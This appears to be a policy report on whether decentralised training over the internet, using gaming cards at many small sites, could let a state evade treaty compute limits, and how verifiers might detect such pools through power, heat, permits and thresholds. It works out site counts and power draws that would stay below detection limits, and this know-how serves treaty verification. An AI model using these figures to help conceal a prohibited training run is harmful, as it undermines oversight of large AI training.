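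*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to estimate the connection speed needed to train a model with 405 billion parameters. For the chips to spend half their time computing, ordinary training needs 127 gigabits per second between sites. DiLoCo with 300 steps between exchanges needs 0.7 gigabits per second, which a good home or office line can provide. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) adapts DiLoCo for runs that must survive failures.

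### Splitting one model among many machines

DiLoCo requires each site to hold a whole copy of the model, and a large model doesn't fit in the memory of one or two gaming cards. Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, instead gives each machine a few layers of the model and passes the results from one machine to the next over the internet. In its 2026 model, Pluralis-8B, a layer's output for a text of 4,096 tokens is 671 megabits. Sending that takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second, while a machine needs only about 0.3 seconds for its calculations.

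*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis shrank these transfers a hundredfold. Pluralis designed the model so that everything its layers add to a token's 5,120 numbers follows a fixed pattern that about 51 numbers can describe. The sender transmits those 51 numbers, and the receiver rebuilds the full output exactly. Machines that hold the same layers also have to keep their parameters in sync, so every 20 steps they average 5% of them while training continues.

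This kind of splitting gets easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a model doubles the data that crosses each boundary but quadruples the arithmetic on either side, so each machine has more time to transfer data while it computes. However, a bigger model may need more machines in the line, and every boundary adds another trip across the network.

Some tasks suit slow connections better than training from scratch does. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) covers further training of models whose parameters are already public. Compressing both the layer outputs and the corrections made this training more than 40 times as fast over slow links, with no loss of quality. An owner who starts from a public model also avoids repeating most of the operations that went into it.

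Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well, is also easier to spread across the internet. Most of the work is generating attempts, which a machine can do alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained this way with the help of more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing power as learning from them.

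A more radical approach trains parts of a model separately, each with its own objective, and joins them afterwards. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) came close to the quality of ordinary training with blocks that need only a few gigabytes of memory each. But the tests used small models, and the main shared run took place on a single server with eight A100s.

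### What scattering costs

Spreading training across the internet causes two losses, and they multiply. Utilisation falls because chips spend time waiting for the network, and copies of the model that seldom exchange corrections learn less from each operation. A total in FLOP doesn't reflect the second loss, so a scattered run of 10^25 operations may produce a model that a data centre could have trained with far fewer.

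Charles and colleagues' experiments provide the best evidence on how much learning is lost. They trained models with one, two, four and eight copies, and Epoch AI calculates from their results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, so the same quality takes 1.5 times as many operations. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then with M copies

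extra operations needed = M^0.195

and 10,000 copies would need about six times as many operations as a data centre.

This extrapolation is very weak. It goes from eight copies to 10,000 using four data points, and the largest model that Charles and colleagues trained with eight copies had 2.4 billion parameters. The result is also sensitive to how the data are interpreted. They fitted a single formula to all their results, and extending it to 10,000 copies gives a factor of about nine.

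Both numbers may be too high for large models. With eight copies, prediction error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters did slightly better than with ordinary training.

On the other hand, the copies have to divide up the text for each step, which would be a problem with thousands of copies, though not with eight. DeepSeek-V3 used 63 million tokens per step, or about 15,000 texts of 4,096 tokens, so with more than 15,000 copies, some would have no text to process. The developer would have to use more text per step, and beyond some point the extra text improves the model very little. DiLoCo tolerates larger steps than ordinary training does, but nobody has shown that it tolerates steps this large.

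What counts here is the number of complete copies, which may be much smaller than the number of cards. The owner of 9,200 RTX 5090s, for instance, needs 249 sites to stay below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster. The 37 cards at each site can hold a copy of a model with several tens of billions of parameters. But the loss from having 249 copies means the owner needs more cards, which means more sites and a further loss. The numbers eventually settle as follows:

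| Learning loss | Sites for the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | RTX 5090s | Sites for the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 249 | 9,200 | 2,490 | 92,000 |
| Sixfold at 10,000 copies | 950 | 35,000 | 16,600 | 610,000 |
| Ninefold at 10,000 copies | 1,360 | 50,000 | 27,700 | 1.0 million |

The table assumes that cards at each site run as fast as they would in a hall, and that exchanges between sites take no time. Even so, the larger run would need well over half of the roughly one million RTX 5090s in use, unless the loss is much smaller than the extrapolation suggests. The smaller run would need 3% to 5% of them. Staying under the treaty's limit therefore makes the larger run far harder, but a determined state could perhaps still manage the smaller one.

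### What people have trained so far

Three runs show the range of hardware that developers have joined over the internet.

| Run | Parameters | Hardware at one time | Total FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
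| Pluralis-8B (May and June 2026) | 8.6 billion | About 60 contributors' machines, mostly with gaming or workstation cards, and 44 of Pluralis's own | 3.1 × 10^22 | 0.3% |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo on servers with eight H100s each, which exchanged 8-bit corrections every 100 steps. The servers computed for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took seven or eight minutes. Epoch AI rates the finished model about level with a conventional model from the same period that took a similar amount of computing, which suggests that splitting the training across 14 copies of the model did not reduce its quality much.

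*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest training run of its kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a cryptocurrency network paid participants whose corrections improved the model. Each group trained for 30 steps and then sent only one correction in 64, rounded to two bits. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the difference may be due to better training data. Consilience-40B, a decentralised model from Nous Research, was trained on slightly more text than Covenant-72B but scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers.

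The groups spent 94.5% of their time computing, but that figure doesn't measure utilisation, the share of peak speed they reached. The amount of text processed per round implies that 20 groups together did about 8 × 10^16 operations per second, which is around 22% of their peak if each had exactly eight B200s.

The connections may also have been faster than reported. With Lidin and colleagues' settings, each group's compressed corrections take up about two gigabytes, and every group downloads the corrections of up to 20 groups. This would take ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, yet they report 70 seconds for the whole exchange. A limit of 500 megabytes per second would fit that time much better, but it is eight times as fast and well beyond most home connections. The downloads also grow with the number of groups, so if 950 sites used the same design, each would have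 to download nearly 50 times as much per round.

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B show that sites can train a model together over the internet, but each site in these runs was a small piece of a data centre. Eight B200s hold about 18 H100-equivalents, so a single Covenant group would already exceed the draft treaty's limit. For untracked hardware, Pluralis-8B is the more relevant run, although it was much smaller. (It is also a different model from the 8-billion-parameter one that Pluralis had trained by the end of 2025.)

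Pluralis admitted only gaming cards, workstation cards and one data-centre chip, the L40S, to its training run. Machines from 330 contributors took part over 40 days, and 55% of them had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Training slowed when many left at once, but it recovered without anyone stepping in. Avraham and colleagues report that the pool processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s with the same peak speed would have.

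Gaming cards did less of this work than the 55% suggests, and probably supplied only about a sixth of the pool's computing power. The first and last parts of the model ran only on Pluralis's own machines, which made up 30% of that power. Pluralis also kept four machines on each of the five middle parts. If these were as powerful as its others, the company supplied more than half of the total. Gaming cards are also slower than the other permitted types, which lowers their share further.

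The contributors' machines were also unlike typical gaming PCs. They had a median of 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times what a gamer would buy, and a median download speed of 703 megabits per second. Many were probably servers in rental centres. The run is therefore good evidence that someone could link untracked cards at many small commercial sites, but weaker evidence that they could link cards in people's homes.

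The contributors' machines ran the middle parts of the model at about 20% of peak speed. At that rate, doing 10^25 operations in 100 days would take about 27,600 RTX 5090s, three times as many as would be needed in a single building, not counting any loss of learning. Bandwidth above 200 megabits per second did not help. Delay mattered more: machines with the longest delays did about 40% less work than those with the shortest, though partly because they had slower cards.

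It is also uncertain how well the design would scale. The 10^25 run would need a pool about 130 times as fast. Pluralis capped contributors at 60, and it chose not to add machines to the slowest part of the model because more copies would have drifted further apart. The first contributors slowed the system that machines use to find one another by a factor of nine or ten. Avraham and colleagues compared the model's progress with that of a model trained on a conventional cluster and found only a small gap. But the model on the cluster used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm those two methods did to the model's progress.

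### How many cards could someone recruit?

The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, in which people lend their computers to simulate how proteins fold. At its peak in 2020, it reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. Epoch AI calculates that a 100-day training run at that rate would total about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly as many as were used to train GPT-4.

This conversion assumes that a pool could train a model as fast as it simulated proteins. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn against reading the figure that way because the two workloads are very different. A protein simulation splits into separate jobs, so a volunteer's computer can work for hours without exchanging data with any other. The conversion also ignores time spent waiting on the network and any lost learning, and it assumes that a brief peak lasted 100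 days.

Counting graphics cards is a better way to use the precedent. Kryś and colleagues put the peak at 280,000 graphics cards, which supplied about 94% of the operations, and 4.8 million ordinary processors. If 280,000 people each lent today's average card, which performs 46 trillion operations per second, the pool would hold about 13,000 H100-equivalents. At 20% utilisation it would perform 2.6 × 10^18 useful operations per second, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure. The conversion is about right by coincidence, because cards have sped up by about as much as training would slow them down. After a sixfold loss in learning efficiency, the pool's training run would be equivalent to a data-centre run of 4 × 10^24 operations.

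Most of those cards could not join a run like Pluralis's, which required at least 24 gigabytes of memory. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 have enough, but together they make up less than 2% of the cards in use, so a random 280,000 cards would include only about 5,000 of them. A developer could split the model into smaller pieces to suit weaker cards, but data would then have to cross the network more often.

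People contribute far more hardware when they are paid than when they volunteer. Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people to solve puzzles on graphics cards, a process known as mining. Nobody counted the cards, but the network's speed allows a rough estimate. In the last months of mining, the network tried about 900 trillion solutions per second. An older card could try about 30 million per second and a fast one about 100 million. If the average was between 45 and 90 million, miners were running 10 to 20 million cards. The lower end is more likely, because purpose-built mining machines did some of the work.

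Ten million cards would be about 35 times as many as Folding@home had. If they had all matched the average RTX 30 card, their combined computing power would have equalled about 340,000 H100s. At 20% utilisation, that would have been enough for nearly six simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, or about one if learning were six times less efficient. Their actual computing power was lower because many miners used older cards without matrix units.

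Mining was also much easier than training. Each card worked alone, needed only a few gigabytes of memory and sent almost no data. The network paid miners in new coins, whereas the organiser of a training run would have to find money to pay the cards' owners or persuade them to accept a share in the model. Ethereum mining shows how many owners will rent out a card if they are paid enough, but not that their cards could train a model together.

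Open recruitment is also a poor way to break a treaty in secret. Pluralis published a live dashboard of its run, and 612 different internet addresses asked to join. An organiser who needed 100,000 strangers could hardly hide the project from the verifier. A state would more likely buy the cards and place them at sites it controls. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training and reserve "decentralised" for pools that a community supplies. The state could choose identical cards, pay for fast connections and trust its own operators, so we may underestimate what it could do if we judge by volunteer projects.

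### How fast the runs might grow

Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training at the frontier is technically feasible, but that nobody is likely to gather enough hardware for it this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier runs. The computing used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around 2031.

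Epoch AI questions whether the trend can last that long. From the size of Folding@home and of Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, it estimates that the networks have room to grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. It concludes that the fast growth could last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year the networks would use up that room in about one to three years. The 3,000-fold figure is weaker because it is based on the AI data centre that could be bought with the roughly $30 billion people have invested in Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin's machines can't train a model, so the comparison shows only that a decentralised network can attract a lot of money.

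Some experts are more sceptical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on ordinary computers because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Pluralis's finding that delay slows machines more than bandwidth does partly supports this. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that policy fears are overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run. Their argument applies to accelerators but not to gaming cards, which have millions of owners.

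*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) makes the main case for faster growth. Long, who works at Pluralis and so has a commercial interest in the answer, argues that volunteer projects are the wrong precedent. At its peak, Folding@home had about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's planned chips would draw. A network that paid for training as reliably as Bitcoin pays for mining might outgrow any single company, but no training network has yet shown that it can pay on that scale.

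Epoch AI also estimated in December 2025 that Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, was already doing 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take about 130 days. But the settings of the Covenant run imply less than a tenth of that speed, so 10^25 operations would take about four years. A verifier who relied on the higher estimate would think Templar could reach the marker within months.

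A treaty limit of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would stay fixed until the parties lowered it, so decentralised runs could exceed it without catching up with the advancing frontier. If these runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, they would pass 10^25 operations around March 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. If growth slowed to fivefold a year, they would pass those limits in early 2028 and mid-2029.

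## Working out the power and heat that a pool would give off

Power use can reveal gaming cards that no registry lists. Gaming cards use almost four times as much electricity as H100s for the same arithmetic, so a hall of them is easier to find than a hall of H100s that could do the same run. A site with enough RTX 4090s for the 10^26 run would draw about as much power as 200,000 American homes, and other governments would very probably notice it. A site for the 10^25 run would be near the limit of what satellites can find. Scattered cards would be much harder to find in either case.

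### Watts per H100-equivalent

Nvidia publishes a rated power for each chip, roughly the most it draws in steady use. The power needed for a given amount of computing is then

watts per H100-equivalent = rated power × 989 ÷ speed

where speed is in trillions of dense 16-bit operations per second, with 32-bit sums. An RTX 4090 draws 450 watts and does 165 trillion operations per second. About six of them match one H100, and together they draw about 2,700 watts.

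| Chip | Rated power (watts) | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 440 |
| H100 | 700 | 989 | 700 |
| A100 | 400 | 312 | 1,300 |
| V100 | 300 | 125 | 2,400 |
| RTX 4090 | 450 | 165 | 2,700 |
| RTX 5090 | 575 | 210 | 2,700 |
| RTX 3060 | 170 | 25 | 6,600 |

Most of the hardware that registries leave out therefore also uses the most electricity for a given amount of computing. The A100 is a partial exception, since it needs less than twice as much as the H100.

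The RTX PRO 5500 may be another. If it draws 575 watts like the RTX 5090 but keeps its full speed when adding in 32-bit precision, it would need only about 1,350 watts per H100-equivalent.

### The running example in megawatts

At 30% utilisation, the 10^25 run takes 23,300 RTX 4090s, which draw 10.5 megawatts. The 3,900 H100s that could do the same run draw 2.7 megawatts. The 10^26 run needs ten times as much power, 105 megawatts for the gaming cards and 27 for the H100s.

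These figures leave out the site's other equipment. When it has no better data, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to account for processors, memory, networking and other computing equipment. An H100 and its share of that equipment would then draw 1.2 kilowatts, which agrees with Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s. Epoch AI adds another 20% for cooling and power supplies at sites owned by giants such as Google and Amazon, and 40% at sites with other owners.

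| Chip | Chips alone, 10^25 run (MW) | Whole site, 10^25 run (MW) | Chips alone, 10^26 run (MW) | Whole site, 10^26 run (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.7 | 6 to 7 | 27 | 57 to 67 |
| A100 | 4.9 | 10 to 12 | 49 | 100 to 120 |
| V100 | 9.3 | 19 to 23 | 93 | 190 to 230 |
| RTX 4090 | 10.5 | 22 to 26 | 105 | 220 to 260 |
| RTX 5090 | 10.6 | 22 to 26 | 106 | 220 to 260 |

The factor of 1.74 comes from Nvidia's newest AI servers, so it is only a rough guide for gaming cards. Servers with gaming cards usually have simpler networks, which would lower the factor.

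Utilisation matters more than these overheads. The next table gives the power of the whole site, with the 40% allowance for cooling.

| Utilisation | RTX 4090s, 10^25 run (MW) | RTX 4090s, 10^26 run (MW) | H100s, 10^25 run (MW) | H100s, 10^26 run (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13 | 130 | 3 | 33 |
| 30% | 26 | 260 | 7 | 67 |
| 20% | 38 | 380 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 77 | 770 | 20 | 200 |

The lower rows are upper limits, because a card waiting for data draws less than its rated power. The top row is close to what Sun and colleagues measured on 64 RTX 4090s. To be sure of finding a gaming-card hall for the 10^25 run, a verifier should therefore look for one drawing about 13 megawatts.

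Some relevant clusters are smaller still. If each card is rated at 575 watts, Weimob's planned 5,000 RTX PRO 5500s would draw about 7 megawatts, including overheads. They could do 10^25 operations in about half a year. A hall of RTX 4090s sized for a run of 10^24 operations, the most the draft treaty would allow, would draw under 3 megawatts.

### What satellites can find

The best public evidence on how small a site satellites can find is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses show that small sites are hard to recognise, but not the exact size at which detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies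 may have better methods.

Larger sites are easier to spot by their cooling equipment. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt hall of H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is suspicious. A 1-megawatt site would use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a 100-kilowatt site would fit into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

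Epoch AI looks for large data centres by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation, which tend to appear together. But it has found that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips pack more power into each building. Older hardware gives off less heat in the same space, so this trend may not help a verifier find it.

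Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of satellite detection at 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, counting about one kilowatt for each H100. RTX 4090s drawing that much power would provide only about 2,600 H100-equivalents. A hall built for the 10^25 run would be above the limit with RTX 4090s but below it with H100s. With A100s, it would be close to the limit at 30% utilisation. At the speed that Sun and colleagues measured on A100s, it would draw only 5 megawatts, so satellites might miss it.

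Once analysts find a site, they can estimate its size by counting the cooling units. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Estimating computing capacity from that power is less reliable if the analyst doesn't know which chips are inside. A hall with 23,300 RTX 4090s has computing equipment that draws about 18 megawatts. An analyst who assumed the chips were H100s would estimate its capacity at 15,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times the true number. That error would at least be a cautious one, because it would make a verifier too suspicious of old or unsuitable hardware.

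All these limits become less useful as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of six each year, one that takes a 260-megawatt hall of RTX 4090s today will take 43 megawatts a year from now and 7 megawatts two years from now.

### Heat images, permits and catalogues

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so the megawatt figures above also describe the heat that a site gives off. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for this reason.

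The public demonstrations so far involve very large sites. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show its cooling systems and substations. SatVu didn't name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms owns a 700-megawatt mine in the town.

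A heat image can also show whether a known building is running. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a 50-megawatt data-centre building with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone images from March 2026 show finished cooling equipment on the roof, but SynMax found in a thermal review that the building was not operating. Both companies sell such images. Neither example shows that the method can find an unknown site of 10 or 20 megawatts.

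Permits can reveal a site before it opens. Epoch AI explains that American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and local governments often publish the applications, which can be very detailed. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas database, which listed it as "Longhorn Data Center". But permits record plans, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on them alone. It compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with their owners' announcements and found inconsistencies.

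A verifier would also have to ask whether a government that wanted to break a treaty would publish honest permits for the site.

Epoch AI combines all these sources in its catalogue of large AI data centres, which by its estimate covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Untracked hardware is likely to be in the part it misses, because the catalogue counts only AI chips, leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and has weak coverage of sites below 100 megawatts. A hall of A100s from 2021 would probably be too old and too small to be covered well, and a new hall of gaming cards for the 10^25 run would contain no AI chips and be below 100 megawatts.

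### Other sites that draw the same power

Electricity records can narrow the search. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But many ordinary sites also have a flat load, as Koopmanschap and Barten show for loads of three sizes. The last column adds the number of RTX 4090s that each load could support, at 1.1 kilowatts per card including overheads.

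| Steady load | Ordinary sites with a similar load | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and campuses | 9,100 |
| 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges | 910 |
| 0.1 MW | Mid-sized businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations | 91 |

The largest loads are not necessarily the most suspicious. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* lists two aluminium smelters in the Gulf at 1.2 and 1.6 gigawatts, several times as much as a hall of gaming cards would draw for the 10^26 run.

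A verifier that relied on power alone would therefore raise many false alarms. Even with meter readings from every data centre above 10 megawatts, the verifier would have to pick out one illegal pool from hundreds of lawful sites, perhaps more than a thousand, not counting the mines and factories.

A detailed meter reading might help to separate training from other work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody had published false-alarm rates for such a test by April 2026. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reported a method with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on synthetic data, which would mean about 30 false alarms a day if 30,000 data centres were checked daily. Operators who tried to disguise their training escaped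 detection in up to 13% of runs. The method needs a meter at the site, so it can help to check a suspicious building but not to find one.

Researchers disagree on how much a treaty should rely on finding data centres. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory would work better, because a state could too easily hide AI chips among other computers or build a secret data centre. They think looking for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, or about 65 megawatts by their figures. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six main layers of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about finding sites above 10 megawatts, but only if the owner isn't hiding them. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is 10 to 100 megawatts by their conversion.

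A hall of gaming cards for the 10^26 run would exceed all of these limits, even at 60% utilisation. The hall for the 10^25 run would exceed only the most optimistic one. The objection to relying on detecting buildings is also stronger for AI chips than for gaming cards, because a treaty could track AI chips from the factory instead. If the treaty doesn't track gaming cards, detecting the buildings that house them may be the only check on them.

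### Scattered cards

Spreading a run over a few large sites would make little difference to a verifier. In Epoch AI's example of a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites, each site still needs at least 300 megawatts.

In the earlier example, 249 small sites with 37 RTX 5090s each would draw about 13 megawatts in total, but each site would draw only about 50 kilowatts, half as much as a typical mid-sized business. Satellites would detect nothing unusual, and each site's electricity bill would look ordinary.

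Scattering the cards raises the total power draw. Allowing for lost learning, the 35,000 to 50,000 cards in the scattered 10^25 run would draw 49 to 70 megawatts, and the 10^26 run would draw 0.9 to 1.4 gigawatts. A grid operator might notice an extra gigawatt of national demand, but it would have to find more than 16,000 small sites and would have no reason to think they were related.

A verifier can therefore expect to detect large, concentrated pools by their power use and heat, but will need other evidence, such as sales records, network traffic or informants, to detect scattered ones.

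### What happened when governments banned mining

Cryptocurrency mining has shown that the world's grids can power a pool large enough for the 10^26 run. If each of Ethereum's graphics cards and its share of a computer drew 150 to 250 watts, ten million cards, the low estimate, would have drawn 1.5 to 2.5 gigawatts, at least 14 times as much as the cards for that run. Mining is weak evidence of whether governments could find a hidden pool from its electricity use. It was legal in most countries, so few governments were looking for it.

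Bitcoin mining gives better evidence because China banned it in June 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's reported share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August, jumped to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022. The centre bases these figures on data from mining pools (groups of miners who split their rewards), which report where their members appear to be.

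The centre doubts that so much mining could have returned in one month, because miners need time to find or build new sites. It thinks many Chinese miners probably kept mining in secret throughout, while appearing to be abroad. The same data put Germany's share of the world's mining at 3% and Ireland's at 2%, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

The ban stopped a lot of mining at first. Bitcoin's total computing power, which analysts can calculate without knowing where the miners are, fell to 57 quintillion attempts per second in late June. It took until December to recover to 194 quintillion, close to its level before the ban, and much of that growth came from outside China.

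More than four years after the ban, mining in China was still widespread. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports an estimate by the mining company Luxor that China had 14% of the world total in late 2025, or about 145 quintillion attempts per second. A Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025) gives the same share, but it comes from an index that Luxor runs, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate. The story also provides separate evidence that mining continued, reporting that Canaan, which makes mining machines, had quickly recovered its sales in China.

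If the machines use 15 to 30 joules per trillion attempts, as recent models do, China's banned miners draw between 2 and 4.5 gigawatts. That is about 8 to 17 times what a whole gaming-card site would draw for the 10^26 run.

China may be able to find the miners. Reuters reports that the revival is in energy-rich provinces, where local officials may welcome buyers for spare electricity. There is no public breakdown by region, so outsiders can't tell whether the miners are in a few large sites that officials tolerate or thousands of small ones that they haven't found. The case is still a warning for a treaty, because the verifier would depend on the same officials for electricity records.

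Iran's record is also mixed. It banned mining for four months from May 2021 and again from that December. In the Cambridge data, its share was 3.1% in August 2021, in the middle of the first ban, and 0.1% the following January. Some of that fall may again be due to miners who appeared to be elsewhere. CryptoRank's *China is third largest contributor to global Bitcoin mining* reports that Iran had about 0.75% of the world total in late 2025. The network had grown so much that this was about twice the computing power Iran had in August 2021. On the same assumption about efficiency, it would draw 120 to 240 megawatts.

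Utilities have had more success against miners who steal electricity. In Malaysia, the national utility has found thousands of illegal farms, often by comparing the power a local substation sends out with the power its customers' meters record. Inspectors then search neighbourhoods where the gap is large. In Iran, many illegal miners used subsidised power meant for homes, farms or factories, and the state power company paid for tips about them. These methods work because the miners cheated the utility, so they would be less useful against a pool with a proper electricity contract, and least useful if the same government owned both the utility and the pool.

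### How a training pool differs from a mine

Mining machines need almost no communication, so they work as well in a remote shed as in a large hall, but spreading a training run across many sites slows it down. The survival of small mines in China is therefore weak evidence that a training pool could survive in the same way.

Bitcoin miners also use chips that can only mine, so an inspector who finds a room full of them knows what they are for. Gaming cards have many lawful uses, so an inspector who found several hundred in a warehouse would still have to work out what they were being used for.

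Mining is also easier to measure from a distance. Miners have to submit results to a public network to get paid, so analysts know the total amount of mining and can estimate that a seventh of it is in a country that bans it. A secret training run produces nothing public until its owner uses the model, so a verifier couldn't use a public total to notice that a pool was missing from the records.

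## Choosing how to bring the missing hardware into view

Power use and heat can reveal a large hall of gaming cards, but a verifier needs other ways to find small sites and chips in storage. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that training spread across sites too small to be covered by any proposed register could produce models above every existing or proposed training limit, although the estimates become much less certain at the largest scales. The paper also rates six countermeasures, none above "medium" against a state. These ratings are judgements, but they suggest that a treaty would have to combine several measures.

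Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's job into three parts: keeping registered chips from breaking the agreement, getting new chips onto the register, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the first two to remain manageable as treaty limits fall, because inspectors can follow each chip. They expect the third to become intractable, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and are far more numerous than large ones. If a treaty controlled new chips from the start, the verifier would need to search for undeclared ones only once, when the treaty took effect. That conclusion applies only to accelerators, because nobody registers new gaming cards and the undeclared stock of them would keep growing after the treaty began.

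### Lowering the thresholds

A drafter can lower either the performance at which a single chip counts or the size at which a cluster counts. Lowering the chip threshold brings in many more cards for each extra unit of computing power. A register that used the American threshold of 4,800 TPP, whether or not the chip was marketed for data centres, would cover two gaming models, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. About 2.8 million of these cards are in use. They make up less than 2% of gaming cards in use but hold about 7% of all gaming cards' computing power, enough for about 130 training runs of 10^25 operations. Lowering the threshold to about 2,000 TPP to include the RTX 5070 would add more than nine million cards of that model alone, which together hold roughly as much computing power as the RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s. Most RTX 5070 owners have one card and use it to play games.

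A cluster threshold doesn't affect those owners, so it is the better threshold to make strict. But it can still produce odd results. Read literally, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could require an internet café with 50 RTX 4090s to move its PCs into a monitored facility. Universities and animation studios could face the same requirement.

A drafter could avoid this by separating the duty to declare a cluster from the duty to move it. The café would fill in a form and accept an occasional visit, and only owners of accelerators or of much larger halls would have to move their hardware. A state planning to cheat would not fill in the form, but an undeclared cluster would itself be a violation, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove what it had been training.

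### Adding a memory limit

A limit on computing power alone favours chips with a lot of memory for their speed. An 80-gigabyte A100 has as much memory as a standard H100 but only a third of its speed, so a cluster of A100s can hold a much larger model than a cluster of H100s with the same total computing power.

Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher, therefore argued for adding a limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster to the draft treaty. Rahman estimated that this would cut the size of the largest model that fits in one unregistered cluster by more than half. Anyone trying to stay below the limits would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, which would give a verifier more staff, purchases and buildings to notice.

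The limit is most useful against older accelerators, which tend to have plenty of memory but little speed. It is much less useful against gaming and workstation cards, because Rahman counts only high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind in data-centre chips. An RTX PRO 5500's 84 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory would count as zero.

The exact wording therefore matters. If graphics memory counts, owners must register from 16 RTX PRO 5500s upwards, and if it doesn't, from 38.

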